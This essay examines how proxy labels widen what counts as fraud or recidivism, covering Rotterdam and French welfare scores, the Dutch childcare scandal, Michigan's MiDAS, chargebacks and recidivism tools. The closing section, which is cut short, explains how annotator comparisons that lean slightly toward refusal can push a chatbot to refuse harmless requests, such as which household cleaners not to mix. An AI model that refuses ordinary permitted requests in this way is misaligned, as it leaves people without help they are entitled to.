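Merging fraud and mistakes into one label can make a group look dishonest when it is only struggling with the paperwork. Suppose that 2 percent of fluent Dutch speakers on welfare commit fraud and another 10 percent make a reporting mistake. Among people with weak Dutch, 2 percent also commit fraud, but another 20 percent make a mistake because they find the letters hard to read. The merged label is positive for 12 percent of the fluent speakers and 22 percent of the others. A model trained on it would give people with weak Dutch nearly twice the "fraud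 risk", although both groups commit fraud equally often.

Rotterdam's model similarly put people who had not passed the city's Dutch-language requirement in the high-risk group almost twice as often as those who had. Julia Dressel, an expert on criminal-justice technology quoted in the Pulitzer Center story, thinks the model turned honest mistakes into an association between poor Dutch and fraud. This is plausible but unproven. The journalists obtained the model and its inputs, but the city refused to give them the individual labels, so they could not check how many of the roughly 6,000 positives involved deceit, or whether people with weak Dutch had made more mistakes or committed more fraud.

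The way the city chose people to investigate caused a separate problem. It picked some at random and others because of anonymous tips, the model's own rankings, or checks on a particular group, such as all the young men in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data were positive, compared with 21 percent of those picked at random. The gap arises because investigators mostly looked where they expected to find something. It isn't an example of widening the positive class, since the same rule for what counts as positive could have produced both figures.

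A model trained on such data gives scores that are too high if people read them as probabilities. The odds of a positive were 1 to 1 in the training data but 21 to 79, or about 0.27, in the random sample. If the two groups differ only in their share of positives, we can correct a score by multiplying its odds by 0.27. A score of 0.7 has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The correction lowers these to 0.62, which is a probability of 38 percent. This is still the probability of any irregularity, including honest mistakes. The correction doesn't change the ranking, so it wouldn't have affected whom the city investigated.

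The ranking also had weaknesses. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative set. Yet age was the most important variable in the model, and young people got higher scores. Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the model only 50 percent more accurate than random selection. If that means it found 50 percent more positives per investigation, about 32 percent of the people it selected had an irregularity, and the other two-thirds had none even by the widest definition.

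The evidence that an incentive widened Rotterdam's label is weak. A city that pays welfare has an interest in recovering money, and the Dutch authorities gave it broad powers to look for fraud. But a data scientist using old investigation files would also get a label that combines errors with fraud, because the files record whether someone broke the rules but not why, so convenience explains the label about as well as a wish to find more fraudsters.

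Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 and says it could not remove the bias its own tests had found. That year *Gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), warned that a proxy for low literacy could bias the results, and the city accepted all six of the report's recommendations. In October 2025 the city was still revising its rules for algorithms, partly in response to that audit and partly because of the EU's AI Act (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025).

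### Dutch childcare benefits: a finding of intent without evidence of it

The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, could classify a parent's debt as the result of "intent or gross negligence" (*opzet/grove schuld*), a category that combines deceit with serious carelessness. Parents with this classification lost access to the usual affordable payment plan. Officials often recorded this finding about a parent's state of mind just because the debt was large, without examining what the parent had known.

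The authority also used a risk model to help choose which parents to check. Gilman writes that from 2013 its automated system associated fraud with low-income families and ethnic minorities. The authority accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud and ordered them to repay benefits and pay fines, often thousands of euros. Parents had to prove their innocence but couldn't find out which documents were missing from their applications, so a missing document counted against them even though it didn't show whether they had committed fraud.

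The model influenced whom the authority checked, while the classification affected how it treated people who owed money. The classification could have widened what the model counted as fraud only if the authority had used it to label training examples. Critics have concentrated on the model's inputs. Amnesty International calls the algorithm xenophobic and wants governments to ban the use of nationality and ethnicity when scoring people for possible crime or fraud. Braun and colleagues say it remains unclear how large a part the model played in the scandal. The case is therefore better evidence of how an agency can record intent without establishing it than of what a model learned from the records.

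Political pressure is better documented here than in Rotterdam. A parliamentary investigation criticised a basic attitude of mistrust, which it traced to an assumption that 80 percent of recipients were fraudsters. An official who believed this would mark every parent whose case was in doubt as a fraudster, even if the penalty for missing fraud were no heavier than the penalty for a false accusation. When the two penalties are equal, marking a case as fraud carries the lower expected penalty whenever fraud is more than 50 percent likely.

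The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It promised victims up to 30,000 euros each, but Gilman was still describing delays in paying them in 2026.

### France: 600 euros over six months

France's national family-benefits agency, CNAF, also scores recipients, but its label does not depend on intent. The agency's local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households a month. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the model that these offices began using in January 2026. A file is positive if it contains overpayments that total at least 600 euros and span at least six months. The minimum duration is meant to exclude overpayments that would have been corrected anyway.

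The training data are also much better than Rotterdam's. Each year CNAF checks a random sample of 6,000 files, and it built the new model from the samples for 2022 and 2023. Of these 12,000 files, 18 percent were positive. Because the samples were random, CNAF didn't train the model on files picked because they already looked suspicious. It also keeps the model unchanged for several years instead of retraining it on the checks that the model prompts.

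Even so, the positive class has widened. CNAF used the same 600-euro threshold in its previous model, which it designed in 2018. Benefits have since risen with inflation and 600 euros is worth less, so milder cases now exceed the threshold. The agency acknowledges that the new model can target more people. To keep the old standard, CNAF would have had to raise the threshold in line with benefits.

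The model is a logistic regression, which gives each characteristic a fixed weight, so we can see what raises the score. Other things being equal, recipients with a guardian who manages their affairs have 0.3 times the odds of a large overpayment. CNAF says this is because someone helps them with their declarations. People who get more than 250 euros a month from the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low earners, have about 2.7 times the odds of those who get none. The agency attributes this to frequent, complicated declarations and to the larger sums at stake. It also says that people with no income get less attention than those with low incomes because they have less to declare wrongly.

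These patterns suggest that the score largely measures how hard it is for a household to fill in its forms correctly. A newer variable is more ambiguous. CNAF now fills in much of the income declaration from employers' data and invites recipients to correct it. The risk score rises by a factor of 2.9 if someone has lowered the pre-filled income by more than 150 euros a month on at least two declarations and specialist staff haven't checked the corrections. Some of these people will be hiding income, but others will be correcting an employer's mistake.

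In 2024 the score prompted 166,000 checks, of which 7 percent (about 11,600) ended in a finding of fraud. If a flag is treated as a prediction of fraud, it was wrong about 93 percent of the time. Many of the other checks will have found overpayments without deceit, so this figure doesn't measure how well the model does its actual job.

People still misread the score. In a written question, a deputy in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, described a score of 1 as the highest risk of fraud. Replying to a question about the same algorithm, the government said it was looking for errors, whether or not they amounted to fraud. Some years earlier, a CNAF witness had told an Assemblée nationale inquiry that not every overpayment is fraudulent.

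There is political pressure to find more fraud. An Assemblée nationale document estimates that benefit fraud across three social-security funds and the employment service was 5.7 billion euros in 2023, of which they detected only 1.2 billion. CNAF's press kit, *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026), presents a rise in detected fraud from 449.2 million to 508.8 million euros as an improved result. Total checks fell from 31.5 million in 2024 to 29.2 million in 2025, so more checking overall can't explain the rise. CNAF credits better targeting. Staff might also have become more willing to classify errors as fraud, but the totals can't show whether they did.

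Even if they had, the risk model would be protected, because its label depends on the size and duration of an overpayment, not on a controller's opinion of the recipient. An auditor who suspected that the positive class was being widened in France should look at the decisions staff make after a check.

Opponents of the score mostly accept this account of what it predicts. A petition by ANAS, the social workers' association, describes the score as the probability of belonging to a target group with an overpayment. Opponents object to who gets flagged. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net and its allies are challenging the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and cite an internal CNAF study from 2025 that they say recognised the system's discriminatory effects. They also object to CNAF's secrecy. La Quadrature du Net (2026) pointed out that CNAF published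 its new model on 15 January 2026, five days before it filed a brief defending the confidentiality of the source code.

### Michigan: how a computer turned averages into fraud

Michigan's MiDAS system applied rules that programmers had written, rather than learning from labels. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it found people guilty of unemployment fraud under those rules without any human judgement.

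One of these rules spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Suppose a man earns 1,000 dollars a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then loses his job. He claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks and truthfully reports no earnings. His employer reports 6,000 dollars for the quarter, which averages 462 dollars a week. The system compares that average with his reports of zero and finds a discrepancy in all seven weeks.

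MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and gave him ten days to answer. According to Gilman, MiDAS was checking claims from as long as six years before, so many people no longer used their accounts, and the agency didn't alert them by letter or email. If a person didn't reply, MiDAS treated that as proof of intent and recorded fraud. It also recorded fraud if the person answered yes to one of the questions. The penalty could be 400 percent of the overpayment, and the rule MiDAS used to find overpayments could report one that had never happened.

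The state reviewed these findings in stages, and the results are easy to confuse. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state had re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965, which is the source of the well-known 93 percent figure. A federal appeals court later attributed this review to the state's Auditor General, but Gielczyk's brief for the Michigan legislature, *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (2019), attributes it to the unemployment agency itself. When Michigan Public (2016) reported the finding, Congressman Sander Levin was already demanding a review of the remaining cases.

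The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the fuller review in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017). It covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed.

| How the state had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
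| Both groups | 62,784 | About 70% |

The state reversed a much smaller share of findings when an investigator was involved, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. It still reversed 44 percent of those findings. An investigator who starts with a computer's accusation and the same averaged wages can easily confirm a mistaken one.

In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The reversals therefore don't mean that 70 percent of these people had been entitled to all their benefits. In most of these cases, the state had found a real overpayment but recorded it as fraud without investigating intent.

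In other cases even the overpayment was doubtful. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account of the later cases, attributes 72 percent of the reversals to the averaging of wages, a method the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, and employers often didn't. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have concealed earnings, though nobody could now prove it. The reversal rates show how many findings lacked adequate support, which isn't quite the number of innocent people. This matters little for fraud labels, since an unsupported accusation shouldn't be a positive example either.

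### Did Michigan want the penalty money?

Michigan's fraud accusations brought in money, which gives reason to suspect a financial motive. Under state law (Michigan Legislature, *MCL 421.10*), penalties go into a fund that pays for administering unemployment insurance, so the agency that made the findings could benefit from them.

According to Gielczyk's figures for each fiscal year, the income of the fund's penalty and interest account rose from 13.1 million dollars in 2009–10 to 26.7 million in 2012–13, the last year before MiDAS, and peaked at 61.0 million in 2015–16. The income had already doubled before MiDAS, but well over half of the total increase came afterwards. Gilman repeats a claim of a larger increase, from 3 million to 69 million dollars in annual penalties, but 69 million exceeds the account's entire income in any of these years.

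The account also includes penalties and interest paid by employers, and Gielczyk says nobody knows how much of the growth came from wrongly accused claimants. The Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, infers that false fraud findings caused most of the growth in the account's balance. In 2017 the state was refunding $20.8 million, about 15 percent of what the account had taken in over the three years to September 2016. But the refunds may have missed many people, and a class action over the same accusations later settled for $20 million.

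The spending figures weigh against the view that the agency built MiDAS to fund its own operations. In each of the system's first two fiscal years, the state spent only about $1.1 million from the penalty account, while income was $29.4 million and then $47.7 million. Federal money covered most of the administrative costs, and the penalties accumulated. Lawmakers allowed a wider range of uses only in 2015, in response to the growing income. They then put $15.6 million into job training, and in later years they used penalty money to replace some ordinary state funding.

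This order of events suggests that the money was more a reason to keep penalties high than a reason for the original rules. Saving on staff explains those rules at least as well. When the agency adopted MiDAS, it laid off a third of its workforce, including nearly all of its fraud investigators, and a system that infers intent from a claimant's failure to respond needs few investigators. No document shows that managers chose the rule to save on staff.

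Penalty income fell by almost half in 2016–17, after the automated findings had stopped. The end of those findings may explain the drop, but Gielczyk also lists the end of a backlog and a real decline in fraud as possible causes. In 2017 the legislature required human involvement in fraud findings and lowered the penalties. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) reports that investigations of unreported pay and similar cases led to $36,756 in fraud penalties in 2018 and $372,250 in 2019.

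State auditors then put pressure on the agency in the opposite direction, criticising it for charging too little in penalties and for paying more than 245 million dollars on ineligible claims during the pandemic (WKAR, *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties*, 2023). More recently, a legislative subcommittee announced 10.2 billion dollars in unemployment fraud, a figure that includes payments to children under 15, prisoners and people over 80 (WHMI, *Rep. Woolford's Subcommittee Finds Billions in MI Unemployment Fraud*). A claim in the name of someone over 80 may indicate identity theft, but it may also come from a person of that age who has lost a job.

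The agency said in 2023 that a new system would replace MiDAS. On 9 November 2026 it fully launched MiUI, which replaces the old website for claimants and employers and which the agency says has robust anti-fraud features (Daily Press, *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI*, 2026). Whether MiUI repeats the old mistake will depend on how it handles unanswered questions.

### If the aim is to correct errors, call it an error score

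Benefits agencies can reasonably defend looking for errors first and asking about deceit later. They must pay people the right amount, and an honest overpayment is still public money that went to the wrong person. Rotterdam told Braun and colleagues that it wanted to discover changes quickly because the longer an error lasts, the more unpleasant the outcome for the resident. A 200-euro mistake is easier to repay than a 5,000-euro one. An agency also can't know someone's intentions before it has spoken to them.

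These are reasons to predict errors, but they don't justify calling the result a fraud score or treating the people at the top of the list as suspects. In Rotterdam, some investigators went through recipients' laundry and counted their toothbrushes to find out who lived in the home. If the most common problem is a change that someone forgot to report, the sensible first step is a phone call or a clearer letter.

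Agencies name these models inconsistently. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, two Dutch members of parliament, Bouchallikh and Bromet (2021), asked about Rotterdam's project under the name "Analytics Uitkeringsfraude", or benefit-fraud analytics. The government later told the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, that the city's public register listed the algorithm under a word meaning benefit irregularity, which is an accurate name. Lighthouse Reports describes how Amsterdam trained a similar model on past investigations with the label "investigation-worthy". That name avoids an accusation, but the label still depends on what caseworkers thought worth investigating. They may have been quicker to suspect people who weren't Dutch, and renaming the label wouldn't remove that bias.

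A true error score would also flag people the agency has underpaid. CNAF's model predicts only overpayments, although by the agency's own count, a quarter of the money its checks correct is owed to recipients. CNAF's reason is fair: after two years, 60 percent of overpayments remain uncorrected, compared with 10 percent of underpayments. This supports giving overpayments more attention, but a model that ignores underpayments still serves the agency's budget better than its stated aim of paying everyone what they are due. The agency does separately use its data to find people who are missing out on benefits.

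Merging fraud with error also makes fraud harder to catch. Gilman reports an official estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion in American unemployment benefits during the pandemic, and she attributes most of today's benefits fraud to organised criminals who use stolen identities. These criminals may fill in the forms perfectly, so a model trained mostly on declarations with mistakes would be unlikely to flag their claims. CNAF handles large-scale fraud through a separate national unit, which finds 30 percent of the fraud cases, compared with 26 percent found through the score.

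The best use of an error score may be to prevent the errors it predicts. CNAF expects its pre-filled declarations to reduce errors considerably, and it plans to use the new model to help prevent overpayments as well as find them. But it also intends to use some of the staff time this saves for more score-based checks. As simple mistakes disappear, fraud should make up a larger share of the remaining overpayments, so the agency will have to keep checking whether the 7 percent figure has changed before it draws conclusions about the people it flags.

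### Chargebacks and genuine customers

Shops and payment companies face the same problem with card fraud. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank can take the money back from the shop, which is called a chargeback. Developers often use chargebacks as proxy labels for fraud because they arrive automatically and each is tied to a particular payment. A chargeback usually begins with a customer's complaint, unlike the reports that banks file defensively about suspicious transactions.

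But many complaints come from the person who made or allowed the purchase. A customer may not recognise the company name on a statement or may have forgotten a subscription. A child may have bought something in a game with a parent's card. Other customers are unhappy because a parcel never came or the shop refused a refund. A few lie to get their money back, which is a different kind of deceit from using a stolen card.

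Suppose a shop has 100 chargebacks. Of these, 40 are for payments made by thieves, 35 are for payments that genuine customers made but told the bank they didn't recognise, and 25 are complaints about goods. If the shop labels every chargeback as fraud, only 40 percent of its positives involve a stolen card. Card networks attach reason codes to disputes, so the shop can remove the 25 complaints about goods, which raises the share to 40 out of 75, or 53 percent. The codes can't separate the other two groups, because they record the reason the customer gave. To tell those groups apart, the shop would have to check, for example, whether the order came from a device and address the customer had used before.

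The same label also misses fraud. Some cardholders never notice a small theft, and others take months to dispute one, so a model trained on last month's payments learns from some stolen-card purchases marked as legitimate. Payments that the shop refused have no chargeback, and nobody learns whether they were fraudulent.

The shop has an incentive to avoid all chargebacks, because each one can cost it the goods, the price and a fee, and card networks may penalise a business that has too many. A broad label that covers every chargeback is therefore suitable for deciding which orders are likely to lose money. It becomes misleading when the shop shares it with other companies as a record of fraud. A parent who once disputed a child's game purchase could then have a card refused by another business that sees only the fraud label.

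## Recidivism tools: arrest, technical violations and missed hearings as proxy labels

Recidivism tools are meant to estimate how likely a person is to offend again, but courts have no reliable way to find out whether someone they released has committed another crime. Offenders hide what they do, many victims never call the police, and the police often fail to find the culprit. Developers therefore have to use recorded events as proxy labels, usually a new arrest.

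Recidivism tools give judges, prison staff and parole boards a score or a risk level. The tools typically add up points for characteristics such as age and past convictions, chosen because people with those characteristics had new arrests more often in past records. The score therefore predicts new arrests, and it predicts new crimes only to the extent that arrests match crimes.

### One group of prisoners, six recidivism rates

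The same group of people can have very different recidivism rates depending on which event counts. *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 30 States in 2005*, by the US Justice Department statisticians Durose, Cooper and Snyder, used a sample to estimate recidivism under six definitions for 404,638 people in the five years after they left state prison.

| What counts as recidivism | Share within five years |
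|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 76.6% |
| An arrest that leads to a court case | 60.0% |
| An arrest that leads to a conviction | 55.4% |
| An arrest that leads to a jail or prison sentence | 44.9% |
| An arrest that leads to a prison sentence | 28.2% |
| Any return to prison, including for breaking release conditions | 55.1% |

Out of every 1,000 people, about 766 count as recidivists if the definition requires only an arrest, and 554 if it requires a conviction. Some of the 212 people counted only under the arrest definition were innocent. Others were guilty but never convicted, perhaps because a witness wouldn't testify. For others, the court's decision may never have reached the records, since the share of arrests with a recorded outcome varied between states.

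The rate in the last row is almost the same as the conviction rate, but it counts a different group of people, including those who went back to prison for a technical violation. A technical violation is a breach of a condition of release, such as failing a drug test or missing an appointment with a parole officer. In comparison, 28.2 percent received a new prison sentence, which suggests that nearly half of those who returned to prison did so without one. The comparison is rough because the return figure covers 23 states and the sentence figure covers 29.

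The arrest figure also includes technical violations. Police arrested about a quarter of the released prisoners at least once for violating probation or parole. An auditor can't simply remove these arrests, because when someone on parole commits a burglary, some police departments record a burglary, some record a parole violation, and some record both.

*Recidivism of State Prisoners Released in 2008 and 2012* (Durose 2022) reports that, within five years, 71 percent of people released in 2012 had been arrested, 54 percent had been convicted and 46 percent had returned to prison. The choice of measure can also affect the size of a trend. Between the 2005 and 2012 release groups, first-year arrests fell by about one-seventh, from 43.4 to 37 percent. First-year returns to prison fell by about a third, from 30.4 to 19.9 percent, according to the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank. The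 two studies cover different states, which may explain some of the gap, but the authorities probably also became less willing to send people back to prison for the same conduct.

The arrest label may itself have widened over an earlier period. In 12 states that took part in both studies, the share of people with a new arrest within three years rose from 66.9 percent for those released in 1994 to 69.3 percent for those released in 2005. After Durose and colleagues adjusted for changes in the prison population, the 2005 figure was 71.6 percent. Over the same period, local police began sending more records of minor offences to the state databases. Public-order offences, such as disorderly conduct, grew from 22.9 to 36.0 percent of first arrests, while the share of people with an arrest for violence barely changed (21.3 and 21.8 percent).

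We would expect this pattern if the databases had started to include milder cases. Durose and colleagues can't tell whether the records or the behaviour changed. If the records changed, a model trained on the later data would have learned a broader definition of "rearrest", although nobody had edited the definition or had any reason to want a higher count.

### What COMPAS, PATTERN and the Public Safety Assessment count

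COMPAS is a commercial tool made by Northpointe. Its guide for practitioners says the recidivism score is meant to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. To test the score, Northpointe counted arrests that led to a charge and a court filing.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. It counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, but left out traffic tickets, some municipal offences and arrests for missing a court hearing. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had received a medium or high score.

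This gap set off a long argument about what makes a score fair. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues point out in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) that much of the research that followed treated arrests as an accurate record of who had offended. A "false positive" in ProPublica's data is someone with a high score and no recorded arrest, and some of these people may have committed undetected crimes. Equalising error rates between groups on such data makes the tool fair as a predictor of arrest, but may not make it fair as a predictor of crime.

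Misapplying the follow-up period can also inflate a recidivism rate, even when the definition of a recidivist doesn't change. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had failed to apply its two-year cutoff to recidivists. People whom ProPublica couldn't follow for two full years were therefore more likely to stay in the data if they had a new arrest, which made the recidivism rate too high.

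The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism* says that PATTERN, the federal prison system's tool, assesses people's risk of "engaging in crime" after release. The label is broader. According to the institute's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), it covers any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years. Drunk driving counts, but other traffic offences don't. Returns for breaking release conditions also count, so someone can become a positive example by missing meetings with a probation officer.

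The Bureau of Prisons reported a recidivism rate of 12.4 percent for 29,946 people released under the First Step Act, a 2018 prison reform. *Technically Speaking* (Bhati, 2023) shows that technical violations made up 31 percent of the recidivism cases and that the rate without them was 8.5 percent. PATTERN's developers used data on earlier releases, so the share in the tool's training labels may be different.

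As with errors in benefit claims, an agency can reasonably predict technical violations, but it shouldn't call the result a risk of crime. PATTERN's scores also affect how soon people leave prison. Eligible prisoners at the two lower risk levels can earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days in approved programmes, while those at the two higher levels can earn 10.

PATTERN overestimates the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people compared with white people, even for the outcome it was built to predict. Among men rated medium risk, 63 percent of white men and 55 percent of Black men had a new arrest or returned to custody within three years. The National Institute of Justice thinks using reconviction as the label might reduce the difference, but a better label wouldn't necessarily fix it.

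The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) helps judges decide whom to release before trial. *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) called one of the tool's outcomes "new criminal activity" and defined it as an arrest for an offence that can carry a jail or prison sentence. By May 2020, APPR, the project that promotes the tool, had changed the name to "new criminal arrest", which matches the label, as its *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) shows. But APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) still explains community safety as minimising the likelihood of rearrest.

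The tools also define violence differently. PATTERN's violent outcome includes arrests for weapons offences. The PSA generally counts an offence as violent only if someone caused or tried to cause physical injury, and it excludes threats. A man arrested for carrying an illegal gun could therefore be labelled a violent recidivist in PATTERN's data but a non-violent one in the PSA's.

### How a missed hearing came to stand for flight

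The PSA's third outcome is failure to appear. It counts even one missed court date before the end of the case if the court issued an arrest warrant, unless the defendant was in custody at the time.

Judges traditionally worry about flight, which is more serious than a missed hearing. In a 1951 Supreme Court case, Justice Robert Jackson described the risk of bail as the accused taking flight. *Defining Flight Risk* (Gouldin, 2018) argues that courts and researchers have since grouped very different kinds of behaviour into a single category of "nonappearance risk". Gouldin distinguishes three groups: people who flee the area, people who stay but persistently avoid court, and people who miss a date for reasons that a court could cheaply prevent.

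*Court Nonappearance and New Case Filings* (Kennedy, Blair and Wosje, 2022) notes that courts usually define failure to appear by whether a warrant was issued, and that many databases have no separate entry for a missed date. A warrant doesn't show why the person was absent. Some judges issue one at once, while others wait until the end of the day or allow a grace period, so whether someone delayed by a late bus gets a positive label can depend on the judge.

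A tool trained on these records predicts missed hearings, but a judge concerned about flight can easily read its output as a prediction of flight. The PSA's risk factors also include earlier failures to appear. If a defendant missed two hearings in the past two years because she had no childcare, they are coded the same way as those of someone who was hiding, in both the inputs and the label.

Kennedy and colleagues cite a finding that only 3 percent of felony defendants who missed court in large urban counties were still fugitives a year later. Suppose a tool gives a defendant a 20 percent chance of failing to appear. If the 3 percent figure applies to people like him, his chance of still being a fugitive after a year is 0.2 × 0.03, or 0.6 percent. The 0.6 percent figure underestimates the chance of deliberate evasion, because the other 97 percent include people who hid until the police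 found them.

Remote hearings provide further evidence that practical obstacles cause many absences. In El Paso, Texas, the rate of missed appearances fell from 13.6 percent in January 2019 to 4.4 percent in April 2021, after the courts introduced video hearings. Video should help someone who can't leave work much more than it helps someone who has fled to another state. But the pandemic changed much else in the courts during those years, so the whole fall can't be credited to video.

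Kennedy and colleagues propose splitting the label into "nonappearance", where a person missed a required date but tried to put it right within a set time, and "abscondence", where the person made no attempt. This would keep some of the information about intent that fraud labels often lose, and a clerk could apply it without guessing anyone's motives. "Abscondence" would still be somewhat broad, since some people stay away because they fear that the court will jail them on the warrant or because they can't afford bail.

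### Arrests miss most crimes, and miss them unevenly

Arrests include some innocent people, which makes the label too broad, but they also miss most crimes. Fogliato and colleagues cite a national survey in which only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019 were reported to the police. Many reported crimes never lead to an arrest.

The researchers examined nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The table gives the share of these incidents that ended in an arrest.

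| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Police arrested white offenders more often than Black offenders for every offence. Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

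Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. Differences in record-keeping could also contribute, because some departments may not report incidents that end without an arrest. The researchers' statistical models don't isolate an effect of race, since the estimated effect changed in size and direction depending on which crimes they included.

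The difference between the cities could considerably affect a training label. If victims in both cities report 40 percent of assaults, someone who commits one simple assault has about a 10 percent chance of arrest in Memphis (0.4 × 0.26) and a 22 percent chance in Nashville. Someone who commits five has about a 42 percent chance of at least one arrest in Memphis and a 70 percent chance in Nashville, assuming each assault is independent of the others. The label is therefore more reliable for identifying repeat offenders than occasional ones, but people who commit the same number of assaults are still more likely to be labeled positive in Nashville than in Memphis.

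Arrests for drug and traffic offences are biased in the opposite direction. Police find these crimes largely by looking for them, and Fogliato and colleagues point to ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. A label that counts any arrest can therefore exaggerate the offending of Black people where police patrol heavily and understate it where police solve few assaults. Researchers often count only arrests for violent crimes to avoid the exaggeration, but this doesn't fix the understatement. Because few rapes lead to an arrest, a tool trained on these arrests may also underestimate the risk from sex offenders compared with people who commit assaults.

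Arrest data can produce a recidivism rate close to the true one even when many individual labels are wrong. Suppose 1,000 people return to each of two neighbourhoods, and 300 in each commit a new crime. In the first, police stop people constantly and arrest 180 of the 300, along with 70 people who have done nothing illegal. In the second, police respond slowly and arrest 90 of the 300, along with 10 innocent people. The recorded recidivism rates are 25 percent and 10 percent, against a true rate of 30 percent in both. The first rate is close, yet 190 of the labels behind it are wrong (120 missed offenders and 70 innocent people). A model trained on the labels from both neighbourhoods would predict two and a half times the risk for people in the first, although they offend equally often.

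Using convictions would remove many of the 80 innocent people, but it couldn't add any of the 330 offenders whom the police never arrested. It would also drop some guilty people whose cases failed. A prosecutor's decision to file charges is a compromise between arrest and conviction, and Kennedy and colleagues recommend it for pretrial tools.

### Did fear of blame widen the outcomes?

Officials have reason to prefer tools that predict broad outcomes. If a judge releases a man who then kills someone, the judge may be in the newspapers, whereas nobody can prove that a man kept in jail would have stayed out of trouble. A tool that predicts any arrest gives higher probabilities than one that predicts only convictions for violence, and a higher probability makes detention easier to defend.

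Gouldin (2016), in *Disentangling Flight Risk from Dangerousness*, argues that judges may overestimate both flight and danger when they consider them together, and that separating them could give judges "much-needed political cover" against pressure to detain. But her argument concerns how judges decide, and developers may have chosen their labels for quite different reasons. A change in Florida is a slightly closer example. In the early 2010s, the state stopped distinguishing between wilful and other missed court dates, and barred defendants with past excused absences from release on their own recognisance (a promise to return). This deliberately widened the set of absences that counted against defendants, but it changed a release rule rather than a tool's training label.

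Direct evidence of institutional incentives is weaker here than in fraud scoring, where Michigan's unemployment agency could benefit from the penalties it imposed and a Dutch parliamentary inquiry documented officials' mistrust of parents. For COMPAS, PATTERN and the PSA, no known memo shows anyone choosing arrest over conviction as the label for fear of being blamed.

The makers and users of these measures give more practical reasons. The Bureau of Justice Statistics used arrests in a later study of the 2005 releases because arrest records gave the details of offences for all 30 states. Pretrial tools can hardly use convictions, since most would come after the original case and the release period had ended. PATTERN seems to have taken its outcome from an older prison tool, which already predicted rearrest or return to custody within three years. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The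 First Step Act's Risk and Needs Assessment Program*, PATTERN's developers worked under time pressure and drew heavily on that tool.

A simple wish for more positives also doesn't explain some of the choices. Northpointe required a court filing in its own test, and the PSA ignores offences that can't lead to jail. When the Bureau of Prisons reported on the First Step Act, a narrow definition would have made the reform look better, with a recidivism rate of 8.5 percent instead of 12.4 percent. The Bureau published the higher figure, and the breakdown became public only after the Council on Criminal Justice asked for the data.

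Convenience is therefore the better-supported explanation, but it doesn't rule out fear of blame, because officials who are comfortable with a broad outcome have little reason to pay for a better one. PATTERN may eventually provide a test. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a reconviction measure, but a year later the National Institute of Justice still couldn't say when the data would be ready. If the data arrive and the government keeps rearrest and technical violations as its label, it can no longer cite missing records as the reason.

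## Reward models and safety classifiers: how "harmful" grows to cover harmless requests

Developers who train chatbots often ask annotators to compare two answers, whereas moderators, fraud investigators and police officers record one case at a time. Annotators can choose the better answer without a definition of "harmful", so thousands of separate choices set the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests. If those choices slightly favour refusal, the finished model can favour it much more strongly.

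### From a choice between two answers to a score

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners they should never mix. The chatbot writes two answers. In one, it names the dangerous combinations and advises keeping the bottles apart, and in the other, it says it can't discuss hazardous chemicals. An annotator picks the answer they think is better, and the developer stores the request, both answers and the choice.

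The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula for the chance that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a over b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If both answers have the same score, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one scores one point higher, its chance is 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the formula matches the recorded choices as closely as possible.

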